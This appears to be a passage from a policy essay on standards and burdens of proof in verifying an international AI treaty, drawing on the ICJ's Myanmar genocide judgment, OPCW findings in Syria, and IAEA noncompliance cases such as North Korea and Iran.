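On 19 November 2026 the Court for the first time held a state responsible for committing genocide. The Gambia had brought the case over the Myanmar army's 2017 operations against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. The judges found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had meant to destroy a substantial part of the group, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026).

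In *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Marko Milanovic notes that the International Court of Justice again required fully conclusive evidence, even though Judge Charlesworth had invited it to take another approach. He considers this standard indistinguishable in practice from the "beyond a reasonable doubt" standard of criminal trials, and thinks it would apply equally to findings of war crimes.

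The judgment is more useful to treaty drafters for showing how such a standard can be met when the accused state controls the evidence. Myanmar had kept investigators out and failed to properly investigate matters it knew about. Akin explains that the Court drew inferences more freely on these points, as it had in the Corfu Channel case, without formally lowering the standard or reversing the burden.

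The Court also relied on a UN fact-finding mission that had applied a lower standard than its own, reporting what it had "reasonable grounds to believe". Milanovic writes in EJIL: Talk! that the judges treated the mission's findings with some caution but found its methods rigorous. They gave considerable weight to another UN body that had collected evidence to the criminal standard. Under an AI treaty, inspectors could similarly report what they had reasonable grounds to believe, and the council could combine their reports with other evidence before approving sanctions.

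Six judges thought the majority had lowered the threshold of proof by accumulating contextual material, and had not ruled out reasonable explanations other than genocidal intent. Cohen and Shany (2026) object in their paper *Gambia v. Myanmar* that the new approach makes genocide hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity.

According to *The Only Reasonable Inference* (Klamberg, 2026), the judges agreed on the test but disagreed about which inferences the evidence allowed. So a strict standard does not guarantee agreement, even among judges who have heard the same evidence. It is also awkward for nine judges to find only one reasonable inference when six colleagues see others. A court can tolerate this because its judgments bind the parties, but a treaty council that declared the evidence conclusive by a narrow majority would probably have more trouble persuading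 the accused state's allies.

Klamberg wants courts to test whether the evidence supports each alternative explanation and whether that explanation, if true, would rule out the charge. Both tests would be useful in the data centre case. If the host blames a failing cooling plant, the council should ask for the repair records. It should also ask whether the fault accounts for all the excess electricity, because a centre can have bad cooling and an illegal training run at the same time.

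### Reasonable grounds in Syria

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which monitors the treaty banning those weapons, used a lower standard in Syria. Its investigators reported what they had "reasonable grounds" to believe, meaning that they had enough reliable information for a sensible and careful person to conclude that something had happened. They did not have to rule out every other explanation, and there is no agreed percentage for how likely a finding must be to meet the standard.

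At first an OPCW fact-finding mission investigated only whether someone had used chemical weapons. In 2018 the member states voted to let the organisation say who was responsible, and it set up an Investigation and Identification Team. In April 2020 the team found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in 2017. The team stressed that it was not a court and could not make final findings of noncompliance.

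Syria denied the attacks and refused to let the team in. Syria and Russia argued that the member states had no power to give the OPCW this task, which they said belonged to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. They also complained that investigators had not visited the sites of some attacks and had relied on samples and witnesses from groups opposed to the government, so nobody could be sure that the samples were genuine. This second objection is serious, because a gap in the record of who handled a sample might be enough to defeat a finding under a conclusive standard. But Syria was poorly placed to complain about missing site visits while it was refusing the team entry.

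In the Douma case, inspectors reached the scene and then disagreed about what they had found. A suspected chemical attack killed dozens of people in the Syrian town on 7 April 2018. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites a week later, before OPCW inspectors had visited Douma. In March 2019 the OPCW's fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. Two gas cylinders found in the town were central to the case.

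An internal assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer, leaked that May. He thought the cylinders were more likely to have been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft, which would suggest a staged attack. A second inspector had complained that edits to an early draft misrepresented the evidence.

In February 2020, after an inquiry into the leaks, OPCW Director-General Fernando Arias stood by the report and said the two men's views lacked evidence. He said Henderson had never belonged to the fact-finding mission and the other inspector had left the organisation before most of the analysis took place. Henderson has said he was part of the Douma team.

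Who belonged to the team affects how much weight the dissent deserves, but it is not evidence of how the cylinders got there. The mission had commissioned outside experts to study that question, and the identification team returned to it in January 2023. The team considered and rejected the staging theory, and found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian helicopter had dropped the cylinders. This answered the dissenters better because it tested their explanation directly, but it came almost four years after the original report. A treaty that allowed findings on reasonable grounds could require inspectors to publish the main rival explanation, and their evidence against it, from the start.

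The OPCW's members responded to the Ltamenah findings with a fairly mild measure. On 21 April 2021 they voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote in the organisation's governing bodies, to stand for its Executive Council and to hold office. Syria remained a party to the treaty, bound by all its obligations. The members also cited Syria's failure to meet a 90-day deadline for declaring the weapons and facilities involved, which was far easier to prove than who had dropped the bombs.

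Those who require conclusive evidence can accept the decision to suspend Syria's voting rights without giving up their position, because a mistaken suspension would have deprived Syria of some votes until the members restored its rights. They would find it harder to accept the IAEA Board's 2011 decision to report Syria to the Security Council over a destroyed building that the agency thought "very likely" to have been a reactor.

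### When the violation is still going on

The strongest objection to the conclusive standard is that it suits a court, which judges past acts and has time to do so. The Gambia sued two years after the attacks on the Rohingya and waited another seven for judgment. In South Africa's genocide case against Israel, the timetable for written arguments alone runs to May 2029, according to Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026). An illegal training run might finish in weeks, so a council that waited for conclusive proof could get it too late to stop the run.

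The usual reply is that a court can order temporary protection long before it decides who is right. According to Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026), The Gambia filed its case on 11 November 2019 and the Court ordered provisional measures 73 days later, on 23 January 2020. The order required Myanmar to protect the Rohingya and preserve evidence. For such an order, the Court asks whether the rights at stake are plausible and whether there is a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm. It does not decide whether the accused state broke the treaty. The judges were unanimous, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026), although the bench that later ruled on genocide split nine to six.

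The Genocide Convention also requires states to act well before anyone has conclusive proof. According to Akin's summary of the 2026 judgment, a state must investigate once there are reasonable grounds to suspect a crime, and must try to prevent genocide once it knows, or should know, of a serious risk.

An AI treaty could copy this. After a split verdict, the council might order the host to pause the suspected run for 30 days, keep its logs and admit inspectors. Suppose the pause would do 5 units of harm to a compliant host, and would avert 60 units of harm if the run were illegal. The pause is then justified if the probability that the run is illegal is above 5/65, or about 8 per cent, so the 9 per cent from the split verdict is just enough. Sanctions would still require conclusive evidence.

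I think this reply answers most of the objection, but it leaves three difficulties. The first is that a state may disobey the order. The Court found in 2026 that Myanmar had breached the order to preserve evidence. But defiance of a clear order is easier to prove than the original violation, so a treaty could set a separate penalty for it.

A pause can also be a grave measure. Two states competing in AI might regard three lost months as worse than sanctions, and an accuser could ask for one pause after another. A treaty would need to set a fixed time limit on each pause, and could require stronger evidence for each renewal. It might also require the accuser to pay for the delay if inspectors found nothing.

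Some violations cannot be paused. If the host has already trained an illegal model and copied it to other sites, a temporary order would do little, and the council might have to choose between taking a grave measure and doing nothing. Requiring conclusive evidence could then leave a dangerous violation in place.

The host's control over the evidence makes this worse. Following the Corfu and Myanmar cases, the council could treat a refusal to admit inspectors as evidence against the host. Suppose violators refuse four times as often as compliant states. After two flags, a refusal would raise the probability of a violation from 94 to almost 99 per cent, which might complete the proof. After a split verdict, a refusal would raise the probability only from 9 to about 29 per cent. A host whose own verifier always cleared it could therefore refuse inspectors and stay well short of the standard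 for sanctions, as long as the council took that verifier's verdicts at face value.

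## Requiring the inspected state to show compliance

Keeping inspectors out helps a host state only if its accuser has to prove the violation. The alternative is to put the burden of proof on the host.

One reason to put the burden on the inspected state is that it has the evidence. In the data centre case, the host owns the meters and repair records and employs the people who know what ran on the machines. The accuser has satellite photographs and whatever the treaty lets it see. The host also agreed to these checks when it joined the treaty, promising access in return for the same promise from other states, whereas a criminal suspect may stay silent because he never promised the police anything.

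The practical argument for this requirement is that states could otherwise gain by obstructing inspections. Suppose that a state would lose 100 units from sanctions, and that the council imposes them whenever inspectors report a violation. The inspectors catch 90 per cent of violations and wrongly flag 5 per cent of compliant sites, and their visit exposes trade secrets worth 10 units. The expected loss from admitting them is then 100 units for a violator and 15 for a compliant state. If refusing brings no loss, both will refuse. If it brings a loss of 50 units, the compliant state will admit the inspectors and the violator will not, so a refusal becomes strong evidence of a violation. If the loss exceeds 100 units, even the violator does better by admitting them.

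In this invented example, if the visit would expose secrets worth 200 units, both hosts would rather lose the 50 than allow it, so the council would learn nothing from a refusal.

### Paragraph 19

Nuclear safeguards come closest to requiring the inspected state to show compliance. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections. Their agreements with the agency follow a model, INFCIRC/153, that its Board approved in 1971. Paragraph 19 of the model deals with diversion, which means moving safeguarded nuclear material into weapons. It allows the Board to report a state to the Security Council if the agency is "not able to verify" that none has occurred. The agency therefore does not have to prove that diversion took place.

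Before reporting, the Board must consider how much assurance the inspections have provided. It must also give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to supply whatever reassurance is missing. Paragraph 18 lets the Board demand any step that is "essential and urgent" for verification, and the state cannot delay that step by starting arbitration.

The safeguards textbook *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation* (Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues, 2019) concludes that the Board can act whenever a state frustrates the inspectors' work, without reaching a "guilty" verdict. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, traces the rule to the negotiators' doubts that the agency could ever prove diversion in practice. Inspectors are much more likely to find signs of weapons work than an actual weapon. For the same reason, the model agreement also covers diversion "for purposes unknown", so the agency does not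 have to show what the missing material was for.

The IAEA's founding Statute has its own rule, Article XII.C, which gives the Board some discretion in deciding whether a state is in noncompliance. In a passage Findlay quotes from *Defining Noncompliance*, Carlson suggests that Article XII.C applies to clear cases, such as detected diversion or a refusal to allow inspections. Paragraph 19 can apply to some of those cases, but it also covers cases in which the agency's investigations are inconclusive. The agency's lawyers took a similar view in November 2003, advising that the Board could act on a remaining suspicion even if nobody could prove noncompliance.

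In the Arms Control Association's *Staying Credible*, Peter Jenkins, a former British representative to the IAEA, points out that "not able to verify" could mean two things. The state may have made verification impossible by withholding cooperation, or the inspectors may lack sufficient grounds to say that no diversion took place. Under the second meaning, a state could cooperate fully and still receive this finding.

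The Board's 2025 finding against Iran fits the first meaning. According to a BBC report in Saudi Gazette, the resolution said that Iran had failed to cooperate fully and that the agency therefore could not verify that there had been no diversion.

Carlson writes that if a state cooperates, the Board cannot infer diversion just because it does not know what some material was for. The Board needs enough evidence to conclude that diversion is more likely than not, and the agency must seriously investigate any reasonable explanation. But a state that failed to declare nuclear material has to satisfy the agency that the failure was unrelated to diversion. If a state refuses to cooperate, the refusal is itself a serious breach, so the Board does not need to decide whether diversion took place.

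This shifts less of the burden than the wording of paragraph 19 seems to allow. The state must explain itself and may not obstruct, but if it meets both requirements, it still gets the benefit of the doubt on the main charge.

Carlson also accepts that a state may have good reason to close a site temporarily, such as a major safety problem. The state must then make a good-faith effort to satisfy the agency in some other way. By that test, air strike damage could excuse Iran for keeping inspectors away from the bombed sites for a limited time, but only if Iran tried to find an alternative.

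Another dispute concerns how much a state must account for. In 2012 the IAEA reported that Iran had not diverted any declared material, but that the agency could not give credible assurance that Iran had no undeclared material. Arms Control Law's *The IAEA Applies Incorrect Standards, Exceeding its Legal Mandate* (2012) accepted that Iran's safeguards agreement called for the first judgement, but argued that the agency was holding Iran to the wrong standard.

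West Germany and Japan also once favoured limiting safeguards to declared material, as Rosenthal and colleagues recount, while the United States argued that "all" nuclear material included any that a state had hidden. The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991 settled the question in practice. The wider reading is more convincing, because the narrower one would let a state escape the rule by declaring nothing.

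### North Korea, 1992–93

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and should have concluded a safeguards agreement within 18 months, but took more than six years. On 4 May 1992 it gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material, and inspectors arrived three weeks later.

The inspectors' samples did not match North Korea's declaration. Americium slowly builds up in purified plutonium, so chemists can estimate when the plutonium was purified. Findlay reports that the analysis pointed to at least one earlier, undeclared round of plutonium separation. The agency also suspected that two undeclared sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex held waste from the separation. Samples of that waste could have helped show how much plutonium North Korea had made.

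Hans Blix, then the agency's Director General, gave North Korea many chances to correct its account. The obvious next step was a special inspection, which the model agreement provides for when routine access is not enough. Blix knew how sensitive this was, so he first asked for "visits" to the two sites. After North Korea refused both the visits and a special inspection, he took the case to the Board.

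At a closed meeting on 22 February 1993, the governors saw American satellite images of a trench running from the plutonium laboratory to an underground waste tank. North Korea's ambassador called the images fake. Three days later, using the wording of paragraph 18, the Board unanimously declared access to the sites "essential and urgent", without accusing North Korea of noncompliance.

North Korea announced on 12 March that it was leaving the NPT. On 1 April the Board found it in noncompliance by 28 votes to two, with four abstentions, and reported it to the Security Council. The resolution cited both Article XII.C and the article of North Korea's agreement that corresponds to paragraph 19.

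At that point nobody had proved that North Korea was making a bomb, or knew how much plutonium it had. The Board had measurements that contradicted North Korea's declaration, and North Korea refused to let anyone resolve the contradiction. If the Board had needed conclusive evidence of diversion, it would probably have had to know what was in the waste tank, which North Korea controlled.

The finding came within a year of the safeguards agreement taking effect, but the inspectors still did not get access. China had voted against the finding in the Board, and its opposition also kept the Security Council from demanding that North Korea comply, so in May the Council only called on it to do so. In June North Korea suspended its withdrawal, and a 1994 deal with the United States froze its main plutonium facilities, but the agency never resolved the original questions.

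North Korea left the NPT in 2003. The treaty requires about three months' notice, but Rosenthal and colleagues explain that North Korea had suspended its first notice on the 89th day and resumed the count at day 90 in 2003. It tested a nuclear device in 2006.

Placing the burden of proof on the inspected state is little use if that state can withdraw from the treaty whenever questions become awkward. An AI treaty could reduce this problem by requiring a state to answer any question raised before it gave notice of withdrawal, and by setting in advance a penalty for withdrawing during an investigation, though neither provision would be easy to enforce.

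### Who has to win the vote

Treaties can also place a burden through their voting rules, without mentioning proof. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention allows any party to request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site in another member state. The treaty's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its 41 members, or 31, vote to do so within 12 hours because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty.

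The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has never entered into force, has the opposite rule. Under Article IV, an on-site inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council vote for it.

If a third of each council supported an inspection, a third opposed it and a third abstained, the chemical inspection would go ahead and the nuclear one would not. Abstentions therefore help the accuser under the chemical treaty and the suspected state under the nuclear one. They could easily decide a real case, since governments that are unsure, or have friends on both sides, often abstain. Eleven members of the IAEA Board abstained when it found Iran in noncompliance in 2025, according to Saudi Gazette.

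Once inspectors arrive, the two treaties are much more alike. Both give the inspected state a right and an obligation to make "every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance".

In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no member requested a challenge inspection, even though the procedure is easy to use. This is perhaps because the accuser would look foolish or malicious if inspectors found nothing.

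An AI treaty could use both rules for different decisions. After a split verdict, an inspection might go ahead unless three quarters of the council objected, while sanctions would need a clear majority in favour. This would fit the earlier calculation, in which a 9 per cent chance of a violation justified an inspection but was far too low for sanctions.

### Goldschmidt's standing resolution

A state can also accept an inspection and then delay it until there is little left to find. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, gives an example from Iran. In February 2003 the agency asked to see a workshop at the Kalaye Electric Company, where it suspected uranium enrichment. Iran at first refused. In March it opened part of the site but said it had no keys to one of the buildings. It gave full access in May but did not allow samples until August, by which time the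 premises had been considerably altered.

Goldschmidt (2008), in *IAEA Safeguards*, proposed that the Security Council adopt a standing resolution in advance, without naming any country. Whenever the IAEA reported a state for noncompliance, the Council would then have to adopt a binding resolution giving inspectors wider rights in that state. Inspectors could visit sites, question people, record the interviews and examine original documents, with a 24-hour deadline for access.

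The Director General would report within 60 days on whether the state was cooperating. If not, the Council would order it to suspend enrichment and the reprocessing of spent fuel, which produces plutonium. If the state still refused, all other countries would have to stop supplying it with military equipment.

Goldschmidt thought that if the Council had adopted his resolution before 2003, the Board would most likely have reported Iran in November 2003 instead of February 2006. Iran could no longer have used its cooperation as a bargaining chip. As with action thresholds, governments might find a standing rule easier to agree on before there is a state to accuse.

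The Council never adopted the proposal, which would still require a new resolution in each case. A permanent member could break its earlier promise and veto that resolution. Drafters could avoid the veto by making the wider rights take effect automatically, but Board members might then hesitate to find a friendly state in noncompliance because they would know that the finding would trigger those rights.

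A state could also find it hard to end the extra inspections, because they would stop only when the IAEA had concluded that the state's declarations were complete and that it had no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

### Proving a negative

The main objection to putting the burden on the inspected state is that even a compliant state may be unable to prove that it has nothing hidden. Iraq faced this problem in 2002, when it had to account for weapons it turned out not to have.

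In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, the verdicts were split in 45 cases where the state had violated the treaty and about 451 where it had complied. If the council acted against each of these states unless the state could prove its innocence, and none could, it would act against about ten compliant states for every violator.

The result is much better if the split verdict only obliges the host to admit inspectors. If the inspectors are as accurate as the verifiers and err independently, they would report a violation in about 41 of the 45 cases of real violation and about 23 of the 451 compliant cases. This would clear most of the innocent hosts and miss few violators, but the council would still need other evidence before imposing a grave measure.

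The state may also have proof that contains information it is entitled to keep secret. Logs that would show a data centre's compliance might also reveal how the host trains its models or what its armed forces use them for. Nuclear safeguards make some allowance for this. Rosenthal and colleagues note that the IAEA must take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets, and that a state may withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for some military uses, such as submarine propulsion.

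A treaty can protect the host's secrets and still require it to address inspectors' concerns. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state may restrict what inspectors see, but it must make every reasonable effort to resolve their concern in another way. Goldschmidt likewise wanted inspectors to have access to military sites under arrangements that protected unrelated information. In the data centre case, the host might let inspectors examine the logs on a machine that never leaves the building, or have a third party trusted by both sides check them.

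South Africa shows how far a cooperative state can go towards proving a negative. It had secretly built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the NPT in 1991. The IAEA had to check whether South Africa had declared all of its highly enriched uranium, the material used in the bombs. After President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the weapons programme in March 1993, the agency also had to check that the programme had ended.

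Inspectors could not search the whole country, so they went through years of operating records from the enrichment plant and compared what it could have produced with what South Africa had declared. The two did not match at first, and South African staff helped the inspectors reconstruct the plant's history. By late 1993 the IAEA had found nothing to suggest that the declaration was incomplete.

This worked because the quantities have to add up. Enriching uranium leaves behind depleted uranium, so a state that hides some of the enriched uranium also has to falsify the figures for the feed material or the waste. North Korea's declaration had failed a similar consistency test, but unlike South Africa, North Korea did not let the inspectors investigate the mismatch.

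Even so, the agency did not prove that South Africa had kept nothing. Measurements of nuclear material are never exact, and the model agreement requires inspectors to state how much material is unaccounted for and how accurate that figure is. South Africa also wanted other countries to believe its account, and because it had already given up its weapons, it had much less to protect than a state still competing with its accuser.

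AI training would be harder to account for. Inspectors could count chips and measure electricity, but a training run leaves behind nothing like depleted uranium, and someone can copy the finished model without using up any material. The state would also need records from the time of the run. South Africa kept detailed records at its plant, but a data centre might delete its logs after a few weeks unless the treaty required it to keep them.

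An AI treaty could therefore require each state to keep a register of its large AI chips and a log of what they were used for, starting on the day it joined. This would resemble the national accounts of nuclear material that the IAEA's model agreement requires. If the meters then showed an unexpected excess, it would be fair to expect the host to explain it from those records, and fair to treat missing records as a breach.

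The records would not help a state show that it had no unregistered chips in a hidden data centre. Before the state has to respond to such an accusation, the accuser should at least have to identify a suspicious site, as the IAEA did with the two waste sites at Yongbyon.

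## Leaving the threshold to a political body: the IAEA Board's record

However a treaty assigns the burden of proof, someone has to judge whether an accuser has identified a suspicious enough site and whether the accused state's explanation is good enough. One option is to let a group of governments decide each case without setting a standard of proof in advance. The IAEA's Board of Governors has worked this way since its first noncompliance case in 1991.

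The lack of a standard is partly deliberate. Findlay observes that arms control treaties describe inspections at length but contain very little about what happens when a state fails one, because each government knows that others could use the same procedure against it. IAEA members have never agreed on what noncompliance means. The agency's glossary defines it as a violation of a safeguards agreement, which doesn't help determine whether a state has committed one.

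Findlay doubts that a better definition of noncompliance would settle much. Blatant violations do not need one, and where the evidence is "suspicious but not damning", he expects governments to argue about how to interpret the definition. He would leave the Secretariat and the Board free to decide what qualifies and how to respond.

An episode from the North Korean case supports him. IAEA staff normally treat a gap in a state's nuclear accounts as a discrepancy only if it exceeds 100 grams, and the first gap they found in North Korea was 60 grams. Olli Heinonen, one of the inspectors, thought they should tell the Director General anyway, because North Korea had been evasive and probably had more undeclared material. After considerable debate, they did. But this is a better argument against rules based on a single measure than against action thresholds. A threshold based on the probability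 of a violation would have reflected North Korea's evasiveness.

Findlay also retells a story from Hans Blix, who later led UN inspections in Iraq. A television interviewer asked Blix how much obstruction would justify a special report to the Security Council. He said one flat tyre on an Iraqi escort's car was an accident, but two or three on the same trip might be serious. Asked where he drew the line, he replied, "Somewhere between one and two." He did not want to tell the Iraqis how much obstruction he would tolerate.

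Blix had good reason to stay vague about his threshold, because he could only report to a Security Council that might do nothing. Game theorists recommend announcing a threshold because an inspector in their models often does better that way, but those models assume that the inspector can keep the promise to act.

Flexibility can also help a state correct a problem before anyone accuses it. In 1981 the Director General told the Board that the agency could no longer rule out diversion of fuel from one reactor in India and another in Pakistan, but made clear that he was not reporting a breach. Both governments came under political pressure and agreed to extra safeguards, and Findlay reports that the Director General announced significant progress nine months later.

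### "Shall report"

The IAEA's Statute seems to leave less room for judgement than Findlay wants. Under Article XII.C, inspectors "shall report any non-compliance" to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to remedy any noncompliance "which it finds to have occurred" and "shall report the non-compliance" to the agency's members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. Under paragraph 19 of the model safeguards agreement, by contrast, the Board "may" report.

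The Board did not have to resolve this difference in the first three cases, Iraq, Romania and North Korea, because most members agreed that noncompliance had occurred. In 2003 the Board divided over Iran. The United States wanted an immediate finding, and Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, feared that using the word "non-compliance" in his report would let Washington argue that the Board had to report Iran to the Security Council.

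ElBaradei asked the agency's lawyers whether he had to use the word "non-compliance". According to Findlay, they advised that he could choose whether and when to report noncompliance to the Board, and whether to call it that. They also said that "non-compliance", "breach" and "failure to comply" meant the same thing.

If the three terms mean the same thing, a Director General who reports "breaches" has reported noncompliance, and avoiding the word "noncompliance" has only a political effect. This advice concerned the Director General's report to the Board, so it did not settle whether the Board could withhold a case from the Security Council.

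Christopher Ford, a former American nonproliferation official, argued in *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* (2009) that the IAEA Board could not choose whether to report noncompliance. He was writing just after the agency reported that Iran had failed to declare an enrichment plant at Fordow and a planned reactor in time. He pointed out that the Statute uses "shall", and he regarded noncompliance as a technical fact for inspectors to establish, so on his reading the duty to report does not depend on a finding by the Board. He admitted that the Security Council already knew plenty about Iran, but he thought an agency that demands obedience to its rules should obey them itself.

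Some diplomats argued that the Board could report whenever it liked because the Statute sets no deadline. Ford called this a very poor argument and suspected that those making it wanted to prevent any report.

Goldschmidt (2009), in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, takes a position between Ford's and Findlay's. On this view, the Board need not make a formal finding if it thinks the circumstances do not warrant one. It must report any finding it makes, though the Statute does not say when.

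The text supports Goldschmidt on the first point. Article XII.C refers to noncompliance that the Board "finds to have occurred", which would be odd wording if the inspectors had already settled the matter. Ford is more persuasive about delay. The Board waited more than four months to report Iran after its 2005 finding and almost 15 months after its 2025 finding. Because the duty to report has no deadline, a Board majority has almost as much freedom as it would with no duty at all.

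### Iran, 2002–2006

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group announced that Iran was building undeclared nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. Iran promised an inspection visit that October but put it off until February 2003. It then admitted that Natanz was a uranium enrichment plant. Inspectors also confirmed that Iran had imported uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in enrichment, without declaring it.

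Iran had an arguable defence on Natanz. It said it did not have to declare the plant until 180 days before bringing nuclear material there. Other states with comparable arrangements had accepted a newer rule requiring notice as soon as they planned a facility, but Iran did not accept it until later in 2003. Its argument did not cover the undeclared gas.

ElBaradei's first written report, in June 2003, described Iran's "failures" to declare material and activities. In November he reported that Iran had concealed many aspects of its nuclear work, in "breaches of its obligation to comply". But he added that there was "no evidence" so far linking the undeclared activities to a weapons programme. The American governor on the Board accused the agency of dismissing important facts that its own investigation had uncovered.

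Findlay calls the sentence technically true but unnecessary, and thinks that by "evidence" ElBaradei meant proof. The row arose partly because there was no agreed standard of proof. Years of concealment are some evidence of a weapons programme, since a state with such a programme is more likely to hide its work, but they fall well short of proof. If ElBaradei had stated which standard he was using, he could have made both points without appearing to clear Iran.

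Both sides also had political reasons for the outcomes they wanted. John Bolton, the senior American arms control official, wrote in his memoirs that going through the Board would let Washington "check the IAEA/UN box" before doing whatever else was necessary. ElBaradei had been unable to prevent the invasion of Iraq, and his sympathisers say he wanted to give diplomacy more time. Peter Jenkins, then Britain's governor on the Board, recalled that before the September 2005 vote ElBaradei openly tried to stop member states from taking a step he opposed.

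The delay did produce information. Iran began to apply the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, and its disclosures helped make the November 2003 report one of the longest the agency had written on a noncompliance case. Iran also agreed to suspend enrichment while it negotiated with France, Germany and Britain.

But Iran could use the negotiations to delay a finding. The first suspension deal collapsed in 2004. Iran signed another in November, the day before ElBaradei's next report circulated, on condition that the Europeans would not support taking the case to the Security Council. The Board postponed its decision again. Findlay writes that Iran's mixture of cooperation and obstruction gave the impression that it was "gaming" the system.

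After Mahmoud Ahmadinejad won Iran's presidential election in June 2005, the second deal collapsed too, and Iran resumed converting uranium into the feed material for enrichment. On 24 September the Board found Iran in noncompliance by 22 votes to one, with 12 abstentions. Findlay notes that ElBaradei's report that month contained no "smoking gun". Most of the failures behind the finding dated from before October 2003, and the Board had known about many of them for almost two years.

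It was reasonable for the Board to wait before choosing a response, because Iran's cooperation affected how much good a report to the Security Council would do. Waiting is harder to defend as a way of deciding whether Iran had broken its agreement, since Iran's resumption of uranium conversion in 2005 could not change whether it had hidden material before 2003.

The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 4 February 2006, by 27 votes to three, with five abstentions. By then, Iran had rejected a Russian offer to enrich uranium jointly in Russia and had begun removing the agency's seals from equipment at Natanz. In July the Council demanded that Iran suspend enrichment, and in December it imposed sanctions.

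### Eight cases, six findings

The table lists the eight cases in Findlay's study, using the terms he and Goldschmidt record and the agency's own wording on Syria.

| State | Director General's description | Board's decision | Reported to the Security Council? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Not "in compliance" | "Non-compliance" | Yes |
| Romania, 1992 | "Non-compliance" | "Non-compliance", in a statement by the chair | Yes, for information |
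| North Korea, 1993 | "Non-compliance" | "Non-compliance" | Yes |
| Iran, 2003–06 | "Failures", then "breaches" | "Non-compliance" in 2005 | Yes, in 2006 |
| Libya, 2004 | "Breach of its obligation to comply" | "Non-compliance" | Yes, for information |
| South Korea, 2004 | Failures to report, "a matter of serious concern" | No finding; the chair expressed "serious concern" | No |
| Egypt, 2005 | Failures to report, "a matter of concern" | No finding; the Board endorsed a conclusion by the chair | No |
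| Syria, 2011 | "Very likely" an undeclared reactor | "Non-compliance" | Yes |

Some accounts give six cases instead of eight because they leave out South Korea and Egypt. The Director General reported both states' failures to the Board, but the Board did not find either state in noncompliance. Counting only formal resolutions would give five cases, because the Board dealt with Romania through a statement by its chair.

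The Director General's choice of words did not determine the outcome. ElBaradei used almost the same phrase about Libya and Iran, but the Board found Libya in noncompliance within three weeks of his report and took 22 months to do the same for Iran. Libya had already admitted to a secret weapons programme and agreed to give it up, so the Board could report the case "for information purposes only" and commend Libya's cooperation. A noncompliance finding is much easier to agree on when the state has confessed and nobody intends to punish it.

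Findlay sees growing politicisation in the Board's votes on noncompliance, where the number in favour fell from 31 for Iraq to 28 for North Korea, 22 for Iran and 17 for Syria. But differences in the evidence may explain part of the decline. The Iraqi finding followed a war and intrusive inspections, while the Syrian one concerned a building that no longer existed. The decline also did not continue. In 2025, 19 members supported the finding against Iran, and in 2026, 23 supported the resolution reporting it.

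Governors do not have to say what standard they are applying, so one who votes against a finding might think the evidence weak, expect a finding to do more harm than good, or simply want to protect an ally. Governments would find it harder to disguise protecting an ally if they had to answer separately whether a breach occurred and what should follow, though they could still answer dishonestly.

The Board's votes also depend on having members who are not parties to the dispute. An AI treaty between two governments would have no such members, so leaving a split verdict to their joint council would probably produce a tied vote. Negotiators who wanted to copy the IAEA would need to bring in other governments.

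### Goldschmidt's charge of inconsistency

South Korea told the agency in 2004 that scientists at a state research institute had carried out undeclared nuclear experiments. These included enriching uranium and separating plutonium, the two ways to produce the material for a bomb. The Board welcomed South Korea's cooperation, noted that the quantities were not significant and saw no sign that the experiments had continued. It made no finding of noncompliance.

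Egypt had failed to declare several kinds of nuclear material, including 67 kg of uranium tetrafluoride, 3 kg of uranium metal and some fuel rods containing uranium enriched to 10 per cent. It had also irradiated uranium and thorium and dissolved them in undeclared laboratories. Egypt said it had misunderstood its obligations, and the Board again made no finding of noncompliance.

Goldschmidt, who headed the safeguards department during both investigations, considers both to be clear cases of noncompliance. He rejects the excuse that the amounts were small, pointing out that Iran had used only 1.6 kg of uranium hexafluoride to test centrifuges at the Kalaye workshop and that the Board had not treated this as trivial. (Iran had also used hundreds of kilograms of other uranium compounds in undeclared experiments.)

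Romania is an even closer comparison. In 1992 its new government disclosed that scientists under the former regime had separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium, and the Board told the Security Council. South Korean scientists had separated about 0.7 grams, seven times as much, according to the Director General's 2004 report. Both governments volunteered the information and cooperated. The seriousness of the breaches does not easily explain why the Board treated the two countries differently.

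Egypt's defenders pointed out that its scientists had published some of the work and that some of it was decades old. Goldschmidt replies that if publication were a defense, a state could excuse any secret experiment by publishing something about it somewhere. He adds that some of the irradiation experiments took place between 1990 and 2003.

He suspects that politics influenced both decisions. The Board had not yet found Iran in noncompliance, despite its much more serious violations, and South Korea was taking part in talks on North Korea's nuclear programme. Egypt then benefited from the South Korean precedent and from the Board's wish not to group it with Iran.

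Iran claimed that the Board had no legal basis for reporting it in 2006 because the inspectors had never concluded that there was "non-compliance". Goldschmidt answers that the Board had reported Libya after the Director General used the same language. But if undeclared material and experiments did not amount to noncompliance in Egypt, Iran could reasonably ask why they did in its own case.

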